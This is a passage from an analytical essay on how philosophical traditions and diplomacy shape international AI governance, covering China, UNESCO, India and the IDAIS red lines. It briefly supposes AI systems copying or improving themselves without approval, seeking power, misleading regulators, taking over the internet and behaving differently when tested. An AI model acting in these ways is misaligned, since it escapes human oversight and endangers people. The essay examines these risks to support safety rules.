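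Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder global AI governance. In the report by the state agency Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he added that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all".

Guo could have made a better argument by citing the rule against doing to others what you don't want done to yourself, which the government had put in its own white paper. Amodei wanted China to help slow AI down while America kept its lead, a bargain he would surely reject if the positions were reversed. In the remarks that the two agencies quoted, Guo used ordinary diplomatic language for this serious dispute instead of citing the rule. He also didn't answer Amodei's prediction that, without a slowdown, a swarm of AI agents might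 be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

The US government was no more philosophical. The day before Guo's reply, Donald Trump had played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". He and Xi were due to meet later that month, and AI governance was expected to be on the agenda.

Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, a Straits Times column, that China wants an equal seat in the bodies where countries set AI standards. China's 2025 plan names some of these bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union and the International Organization for Standardization. Both admit nearly every country, unlike the G7. The demand is reasonable on practical grounds, since a country whose companies build some of the world's most capable models is unlikely to enforce safety standards that its rivals wrote without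 it.

### UNESCO and India

UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, went further than most in putting a non-Western idea into an official text. A group of experts led by the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem drafted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which member states adopted in November 2021. One of the Recommendation's four values is living in "peaceful, just and interconnected societies". The explanation says that every human "belongs to a greater whole", which thrives when all its parts can thrive. The Recommendation doesn't use the word ubuntu, but Desmond Tutu had described a person with ubuntu in very similar terms, as someone who knows that they belong in a greater whole and that harm to others diminishes them too.

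The same passage extends the idea to all living creatures and the natural environment, which resembles the thinking of the Confucian Zhang Zai and the Lakota artist Suzanne Kite. It does not extend the idea to machines, however. UNESCO tells governments not to give AI systems legal personality, a position closer to that of Metz, who treats them as tools, than to that of the writers who want to make kin with them.

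Most of the Recommendation does not depend on its passage on interconnection. Its ten principles take a human rights approach, as Okolo and Raji (2026) explain in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. It also encourages governments to use AI to preserve Indigenous languages and knowledge, which a list based only on privacy, fairness and safety could easily have left out. In the Santiago Declaration of 2023, Latin American governments adopted all ten principles and put their own emphasis on Indigenous knowledge.

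The African Union's 2024 strategy does better on this test than the Chinese documents. Yilma was right that its endorsement of ubuntu is vague. But Okolo and Raji note that the strategy lists "risks to African values" as one of four main kinds of risk, along with environmental, system-level and structural risks. That category includes the loss of native knowledge and cultural identity. If the African Union dropped the appeal to African values, it would lose a reason to look for such harms. However, the strategy isn't binding, so governments may never look for them.

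India made more decorative use of Sanskrit terms at its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The organisers arranged the programme around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", which were ordinary working groups on subjects such as skills and safe AI.

The summit's motto, *sarvajana hitaya, sarvajana sukhaya* (welfare and happiness for all), adapts a phrase from the Buddhist scriptures, in which the Buddha sends out his first monks for the welfare and happiness of the many. The motto widens "the many" to everyone. Taken seriously, it would support Hongladarom's rule that an AI system must benefit everyone it affects, not only its users. A government that applied this rule would have to reject some profitable products, which the motto doesn't oblige it to do.

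### Who has a seat

A country can bring its traditions to a negotiation only if it takes part. Okolo and Raji count how many "global majority" countries take part. They use the term for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject. By July 2025 it had 16 signatories, none of them from the global majority, although Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had joined the negotiations. Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico are the only global majority countries among the OECD's 38 members. Five others, including Brazil and Egypt, have accepted its AI principles without being members. Global majority countries are best represented at UNESCO, whose 194 member states include nearly all of them, but its Recommendation isn't binding.

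This gives China's new organisation an obvious appeal that does not depend on what its officials say about harmony. But China is an odd representative for excluded countries. According to Okolo and Raji, it holds 69.7% of the world's AI patents, against 14.2% for the United States, and companies in these two countries dominate the technology. Togo may end up depending on China instead of the United States.

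African governments have also started to organise for themselves. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI that proposed a $60 billion fund. A fund of that size, if financed, would probably do more for African influence than mentions of ubuntu in white papers written by others.

### Cover, or a wider debate?

Sceptics think governments quote philosophers to make ordinary ambitions look wise. The Chinese government is aware of this criticism. According to the foreign ministry's record of its 16 July 2026 press conference, a reporter from the state broadcaster asked spokesman Lin Jian about claims that China was courting developing countries to gain dominance in AI. A question from state media gives a spokesman an easy chance to deny an accusation, so the exchange shows only that officials wanted to answer this one.

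The white paper is much better evidence for the sceptics. The government says in it that the pursuit of peace "runs in the blood" of the Chinese nation and that China has no record of aggression against other countries, but Chinese troops invaded Vietnam in 1979. Vietnam has now joined the Shanghai organisation, so it evidently sees some advantage in membership, but its diplomats are unlikely to believe that Confucianism has made China harmless.

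The white paper's use of other traditions is also suspicious. The government quotes the ubuntu saying "I am because we are" as if it supported the Chinese vision. In Metz's account, ubuntu gives a people the right to resist domination by outsiders, however many others benefit. The white paper leaves out this right, which a mining community could use against a Chinese company as easily as against an American one.

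When India chaired the G20 in 2023, it used the Sanskrit motto *vasudhaiva kutumbakam*, "the world is one family". Indian newspapers reported that August that China had objected to the phrase in G20 documents because Sanskrit isn't an official UN language. A month later, the Chinese white paper cited forerunners of Xi's idea, including an ancient Indian motto, "Under Heaven – one family", that looks very much like the same phrase.

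Western governments also draw on their own traditions in AI diplomacy. The OECD's AI principles, for example, call for respect for democratic values. Egypt, which the former general Abdel Fattah el-Sisi has ruled since 2014, accepts these principles. It has not become a democracy as a result, but few people would conclude from this that democracy is an empty idea.

Defenders of official quotations can argue that they bring ideas into discussions that lacked them. Hornung (2026), in *Why Confucian Thought has a role in global governance*, an essay in the state-run Beijing Review, argues that only reciprocal cultural exchange can support global governance now, and contrasts it with the colonial habit of imposing one culture's norms on others. He isn't writing about AI, but the argument applies to it. Reciprocity would require China to hear criticism as well as praise, both from other traditions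 and from its own. Yan Ying, for example, thought a minister should tell the ruler what was wrong with his plan. None of the Chinese AI documents uses a classical text to criticise Chinese policy, so the sceptics have the stronger argument on this point.

They are less convincing about what happens afterwards, because a government can't control how others use its words. China has said that countries of every size should have equal rights in AI, and Togo can quote that back if the host tries to run the new organisation alone. Whether anyone listens will depend on the voting rules and who funds the organisation.

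## What hinders agreement between traditions on rules for advanced AI?

Even if governments meant every word they quoted from their classics, they might still fail to agree on rules for AI, because the classics disagree. In 2020 ÓhÉigeartaigh, Zeng Yi and three other researchers from Cambridge and Beijing argued that people exaggerate this problem. Their two main claims were that misunderstandings between cultures do more to undermine trust, relative to real disagreements about values, than people often suppose, and that countries can often agree on a practical rule while disagreeing about why it is right.

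The five expected countries to keep differing over how the individual relates to the state, how closely armies should work with private companies, and many social policies. In health care, they thought each region might need its own rules. They thought common rules were most necessary where one country's choices endanger others, for example when automated weapons could escalate a conflict faster than people can stop it.

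### Misreadings in both directions

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues explain that, as of 2020, China's social credit system was a web of separate schemes that could follow different rules. Western commentators have often described it as a single computer program that scores each of the country's 1.4 billion citizens. Financial institutions issued most of the scores, and many measures targeted fraud and corruption in local government. Some components, such as blacklists and widespread surveillance, also exist in democracies.

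Someone who learns that there is no universal score can still reasonably worry about surveillance in China. Chinese courts kept a national blacklist of people who ignored judgments and barred those on it from buying plane tickets. The authorities also used AI to track Uyghurs, which the 2020 paper lists among the uses that feed mistrust.

Westerners also tend to assume, wrongly, that the Chinese government lets companies take whatever data they like. In 2019 the Ministry of Public Security investigated 683 apps and banned 100 for failing to protect users' data. Such bans don't protect data from the state, since a ministry that bans an app for collecting people's contacts can still collect them itself. The United States had no general federal privacy law in 2019 and still had none in 2023, when Gabbott discussed the paper in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*. Chinese scholars pointed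 out that people in China, for their part, often mistake "the West" for the United States alone and overlook Europe's different rules.

Several participants in the July 2019 workshop that led to the paper had attended, or knew of, meetings on the geopolitics of Chinese AI that excluded Chinese participants. This is hearsay from a small group, and officials planning their own country's defence have an obvious reason to meet alone. But academics who exclude Chinese researchers lose the easiest way to find out whether they have misread a Chinese policy. Gabbott adds that in a 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, more than 42% of those of Chinese descent in the United States felt that the government had racially profiled them.

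Translation has also caused problems. Some English versions of China's 2017 AI plan changed "a primary AI innovation center" to "the world's primary" one, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, told an audience that China planned to dominate the industry.

These cases show that misunderstanding is common, but not how much it matters compared with real conflict. To find that out, someone would have to correct people's mistakes and see whether they then trusted each other more. Mistrust also causes misunderstanding, since a person who already fears the Chinese government will more readily believe in a universal score.

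### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

The second claim draws on the American philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus. In 1993 he argued that people with different religions and philosophies could support the same democratic constitution if each group accepted its principles for reasons within its own beliefs. He distinguished this from a truce that each side keeps only until it is strong enough to win. An overlapping consensus can survive a change in the balance of power because every group thinks the principles are right.

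Rawls wrote about overlapping consensus among citizens of one democracy, and in 1996 the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor applied the idea to human rights across civilisations. A Western lawyer may base rights on the dignity of the individual, while a Thai Buddhist may reach similar rights from non-violence, without giving humans a special place in the cosmos. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that the people who prepared the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had similarly agreed about the rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

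Rawls wanted people to share principles of justice, but in 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that they could often manage without shared principles. People who disagree on principles may still reach what he called an incompletely theorised agreement on a particular case. For example, a Christian who wants to protect God's creation and a chemist who hopes to find new drugs can both vote to save a rare plant.

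ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as an example of practical agreement without shared foundations. The example is discouraging because no country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better example, since the United States and Russia both joined and destroyed the stockpiles they had declared.

Agreement of this kind works better for banning a superintelligence than for building one, because countries can ban it without agreeing on what is wrong with it. One that they built together would meet situations that no rule covered, and it would need some values to act on. The 2020 paper concedes that powerful future systems would make it much more urgent to agree on shared values, or to find ways for a system to respect values that people do not share.

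### Too thin, or an excuse

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong objected in 2009 that if people share a norm but not the reasons for it, the norm may become so thin that it has no moral content. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas 2025) shows how this could happen. It discusses a collection of more than 100 sets of AI principles from around the world and finds that themes such as fairness, transparency and privacy recur. Fairness can mean equity to a liberal, social harmony to a Confucian and divine justice to a Muslim jurist. Younas sees cultures creating an ethic together. But if a bank avoids unrest by giving one group better loans than another, the liberal and the Confucian may disagree about whether the bank has been fair, and their shared principle won't settle the disagreement.

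ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply, following the philosopher Johnny Søraker, that several independent justifications make a norm more robust. They agree with Wong that an agreement with little moral content would be worrying, and they don't want one culture to use practicality as a pretext for imposing its values on others. Their reply addresses fragility better than thinness, because a rule that Confucians, Buddhists and liberals all support can survive one group changing its mind, but it can still be vague. A better answer to thinness is to agree on more specific rules, such as "delete customers' location data after thirty days" instead of "respect privacy".

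In 2020 Wong also warned that people can use culture as an excuse. A government or company may say that the local culture lacks a value such as privacy or holds a conflicting one, such as a belief in strong state intervention. In 2018, for example, Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said that Chinese people were often willing to trade privacy for convenience, which infuriated many Chinese internet users. Americans can use China as an excuse too. Gabbott recounts that Mark Zuckerberg told a Senate hearing the same year that certain privacy requirements for facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

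One reply to the use of culture as an excuse is to insist on universal human rights. Wong thought that advocates of this approach had neglected culture, and that they needed to take cultural values seriously both to justify rights and to make them work. Gabbott cites Joseph Chan, a political philosopher who argues that Confucianism can support human rights, and points out that the Universal Declaration says people have duties to the community. A claim about culture, such as "people here don't mind", is more believable when the people concerned make it themselves and could safely say the opposite.

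### Four arguments for one red line

An actual rule is a better test of agreement between traditions than the word "fairness". In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things AI systems should never do. The first is copying or improving themselves, including by building new systems of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance". The others are seeking undue power, helping people design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, and misleading designers or regulators about any of the other four.

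The scientists justified the lines by the risk of catastrophe, without appealing to any philosophical tradition. But one can argue for the first line from at least four starting points.

A follower of Zhao Tingyang would begin with human survival. Unsupervised self-improvement could produce a self-aware machine, which Zhao thinks could end humanity. The argument is weaker against copying, because a thousand copies of an unaware machine are still tools. But copies would make the machine harder to destroy if it later became self-aware.

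A Confucian could defend a ban on AI systems replicating or improving themselves by appealing to the limits of office. Mencius judged that the king of Yan had no right to give his state to a minister, and that the minister had no right to accept it. He compared them to an official who gives his salary and rank to a man he likes without telling the king, though the rank is not his to give. An AI system that builds another with the same powers does something similar, because it holds those powers only for the job people assigned to it. Self-improvement is a harder case, since Confucians want everyone to improve and becoming kinder requires no permission. A Confucian would probably apply the ban to gains in power and not to gains in virtue.

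A Daoist could support requiring approval for AI self-improvement on grounds of restraint. The *Daodejing* says that those who know when to stop avoid danger, and that people who try to act on the world ruin it. A system that keeps improving itself has no obvious stopping point, and each round makes it harder for people to follow what it is doing. Requiring approval gives someone a chance to stop it. This argument wouldn't persuade every Daoist, and Gai Fei, who welcomes superintelligence, might well refuse to sign.

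A defender of human rights could begin with accountability. The Universal Declaration gives everyone a right to life, a right to take part in government and a right to an effective remedy when someone violates their fundamental rights. If a program copied itself onto servers abroad and disabled a hospital, the patients would have nobody to sue or vote out. Requiring a named person to approve each copy would give them someone to hold accountable.

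Younas would question whether all traditions share the fear behind the rule. He argues that many of them treat the arrival of a powerful being as an occasion for humility or renewal rather than a catastrophe. But his examples offer little reassurance. One is the Dajjal, a great deceiver in Islamic tradition who brings terrible suffering before the end of the world. Another is the dinosaurs, which he mentions to show that powerful forms of life can come and go.

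The four arguments begin to differ on whether "human approval" is enough. An engineer might, for example, approve a company's plan to let its system redesign itself overnight. Zhao's follower would still refuse if the result might be self-aware, because no engineer can consent on behalf of humanity. The Confucian would ask about the engineer's character and whether the company's purpose is good. The Daoist may think the company is forcing things, with or without approval. The human rights lawyer could accept the approval if the law gave the public a say and made the company liable.

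This is a near-term problem. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes TC260, China's main cybersecurity and AI standards body, as saying that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" that includes recursive self-improvement. MIRI is an American institute that wants to stop the race to superintelligence.

IDAIS proposes that governments register the largest models and training runs and require developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines. A regulator could, for example, define approval as two named engineers reviewing each change before it takes effect. The four parties could then follow the same procedure without settling their differences, much as Sunstein described. But if the procedure did not cover a new case, they would have to go back to their reasons.

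### A rule that divides them

A further rule could bar governments from using AI to track people's movements and contacts unless a court has found reason to suspect them. The Beijing red lines contain nothing like this. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on discussions in Athens, does list human rights and justice among seven areas for red lines, along with loss of control and cyberattacks, but it notes that the specific lines participants suggested did not have full consensus.

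The human rights lawyer would readily support the rule, reasoning that individuals have a claim against the state to be left alone and that an independent judge should decide on exceptions.

A Confucian would also dislike much of the surveillance, but for other reasons. Confucius said that people ruled by punishments learn to avoid them and have no sense of shame. For example, people fined by camera for crossing on red learn to look for cameras. He also approved of a son who covers up for his father, so a Confucian would not want a system that made relatives inform on each other. But Confucius hoped for a society without lawsuits, so his followers might see less need for the court. They might also let a village keep a record of who helps the neighbours.

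A Daoist could demand a stricter rule than a warrant requirement. The *Daodejing* says that the more laws a state has, the more thieves there will be. It also says that a dull government is better than a watchful one, and a government that needs a warrant for surveillance would still be watchful.

Zhao, by contrast, argued in 2006 that everyone receives full human rights in advance and keeps them by fulfilling duties to others, so people who violate other people's rights can forfeit some of their own. Applying this theory requires keeping track of who has failed in those duties. A government could therefore use it to justify the kind of records that the proposed rule would forbid, although Zhao need not accept that use.

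The parties therefore disagree about whom the rule protects, who decides on exceptions and whether anyone can lose its protection. The Daoist argument is more critical of police surveillance than the human rights argument is, and the Confucian one gives a ruler good reasons to be careful, so the disagreement isn't simply between East and West. If the Chinese government refused to sign, it could not honestly attribute its refusal entirely to Confucianism and Daoism, so Wong's warning about excuses would apply. Many Western intelligence agencies would not want to sign either.

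### What the dialogues have produced

The Cambridge and Beijing researchers continued to meet. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Zeng chaired the third annual workshop together in December 2022, according to *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. These academic meetings could not bind anyone, and their main value was probably the working relationships they built. The 2020 paper argues that such networks can matter later. Arms control experts helped the United States and the Soviet Union see nuclear weapons as a common problem, and ecological experts helped governments coordinate protection of the ozone layer.

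The International Dialogues have gone further towards specific rules. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started them in 2023 with two Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. At the first meeting, near Oxford, participants called AI safety a "global public good", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. After agreeing on the red lines in Beijing, the scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials, who reacted enthusiastically, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

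IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, proposed requiring developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. An international body could later set standards and check that countries applied them. In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese and foreign scientists signed another call for red lines, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

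The fifth dialogue took place in London in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories expected people with little technical skill to have some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They asked governments to recognise cyberattacks and biological misuse as common threats and to work together to prevent them. Governments can probably agree to this more easily than to limits on their own AI projects, because both the US and Chinese governments want to protect their power grids from attack.

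None of these statements binds a government. Most signatories were already worried about AI before they arrived, so the dialogues show that scientists from rival countries can agree on rules, but not that their colleagues or leaders would.

On 29 April 2026, the Chinese researchers Xue Lan and Zeng joined by video a panel that Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill (transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*). Xue gave three reasons why international efforts had fallen short: nobody can foresee all the risks, technology changes faster than rules do, and geopolitics keeps the main AI countries from working together. He proposed "safe zones", subjects on which the United States and China could cooperate, because he said that if one country isn't safe, none is.

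Zeng cited Wang Yangming on the unity of knowledge and action, saying that people now know that advanced AI is dangerous, so they need measures that engineers can carry out and not just more consensus. He also adapted Wang's saying that the mind in its original state is beyond good and evil, suggesting that an untrained AI is like this and then picks up both good and evil from human data. Another panellist, the physicist Max Tegmark, called for international cooperation on AI safety without drawing on Wang, which made this an overlapping consensus in practice.

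The panel also brought out a disagreement that might not have appeared in a joint statement. Zeng opposes superintelligence for now because there is no scientific evidence that people can keep it safe enough. But he told the AI researcher David Krueger that he saw the future very differently, and hoped people would become kinder to animals and develop alongside a "super altruistic" AI. Zhao objects to self-aware machines, so he and Zeng could support the same ban today but disagree as soon as a company claimed to have the scientific evidence Zeng requires. Zeng also said that a mathematical proof of complete safety may be impossible, so they would have to argue about how much evidence is enough.

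Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, criticised Sanders for inviting the Chinese scientists. Sanders replied that if Donald Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists could talk to each other too (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, according to Brian Wong, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed working together on "guardrails" for AI. By September Bessent was proposing that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026), though there is no evidence that the panel changed his mind.

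Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit between the U.S. and Chinese leaders ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments planned further talks for November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning. Such a channel needs hardly any shared philosophy, because the two sides only have to agree on what counts as an incident and respond to each other's warnings.

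### Who gets to define the danger?

Dong Ting, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, was troubled that experts could agree on a threat to human survival and then watch their countries go back to competing. Dong (2025) suggests in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that defining the risk has become part of the competition. Nuclear weapons have a measurable blast, but nobody can prove to everyone that AI's greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence, so each party can promote the definition that suits it.

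According to Dong, Americans talk about existential risk from the most advanced models, which presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and the indispensable partner in controlling it. Europeans talk about ethics and trustworthy AI, which draws on their experience in regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, a phrase that challenges Western dominance. On a smaller scale, companies and academic professions also frame the issue in terms that suit their own position, so economists warn about jobs and philosophers about morals.

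Dong's warning is useful, and Dong rightly includes China on the list. But a definition of risk can serve someone's interests and still be right, and Dong accepts that technical safeguards remain essential whoever defines the risk. The sorting by country is also too simple. Chinese and Western scientists jointly called AI safety a global public good in 2023, and Chinese leaders now talk about loss of control.

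Dong concluded in 2025 that countries should give up on a single framework, let their different systems of rules compete, and learn from each other. This could work well for chatbots in hospitals, where a bad rule in one country mostly harms patients there. It would be dangerous for systems that can copy themselves across borders, because the country with the weakest rules would put everyone at risk.

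In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) complains that American terms such as "frontier threshold" also protect American companies, and that access to Anthropic's Mythos model depended more on geopolitical camps than on safety records. But Dong concludes that even strategic rivals will need to agree on how to test and monitor the most capable systems.

### Conflicts between people who understand each other

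One way to separate misunderstanding from conflicts of interest is to imagine that everyone involved knew exactly what the others believed and wanted. Nobody would then fear a universal social credit score or think that "the West" has one privacy law, and conference organisers would have less reason to exclude Chinese researchers, but many other disputes would continue.

Countries' positions on autonomous weapons, for example, fit their military interests much better than their philosophical traditions. By 2018, 28 countries supported a ban. China wanted to ban using fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield but not developing or producing them, which is not a distinction Confucius drew. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel opposed a ban altogether.

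Poorer countries have their own interests. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before a UN meeting on AI in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills and technology) first, while most other groups put safety first. A minister whose country has few computers may understand the case for safety testing and still give priority to getting more computers.

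The United States and China also understand each other quite well on chips. China wants advanced ones, and the United States restricts their sale to keep its lead. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion when Bessent proposed the system. This was sensible if they wanted any agreement, but it left one of their main conflicts unresolved. Companies compete too, and ÓhÉigeartaigh told Gabbott that if there is a race, it is between American technology companies.

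Better incentives may do more to resolve these conflicts than better understanding. The Beijing statement proposed that countries whose rules fell short of global standards should lose access to global markets. A government would then have a commercial reason to adopt the rules, whatever it thought of the philosophy behind them. But the threat only works if the countries with the biggest markets agree to carry it out, and those countries also have the most advanced AI companies to protect.

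Countries also need to know whether others are keeping their promises. Dong argues that diplomats are wrong to wait for trust, because Cold War arms control used satellites and inspections so that neither side had to rely on the other's goodwill. Independent testers could check a model's most dangerous abilities before release. Its developer could then keep tamper-evident records of what the model does, and use cryptography to prove facts about those records without revealing trade secrets. These methods are still at an early stage and, unlike a missile, a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.
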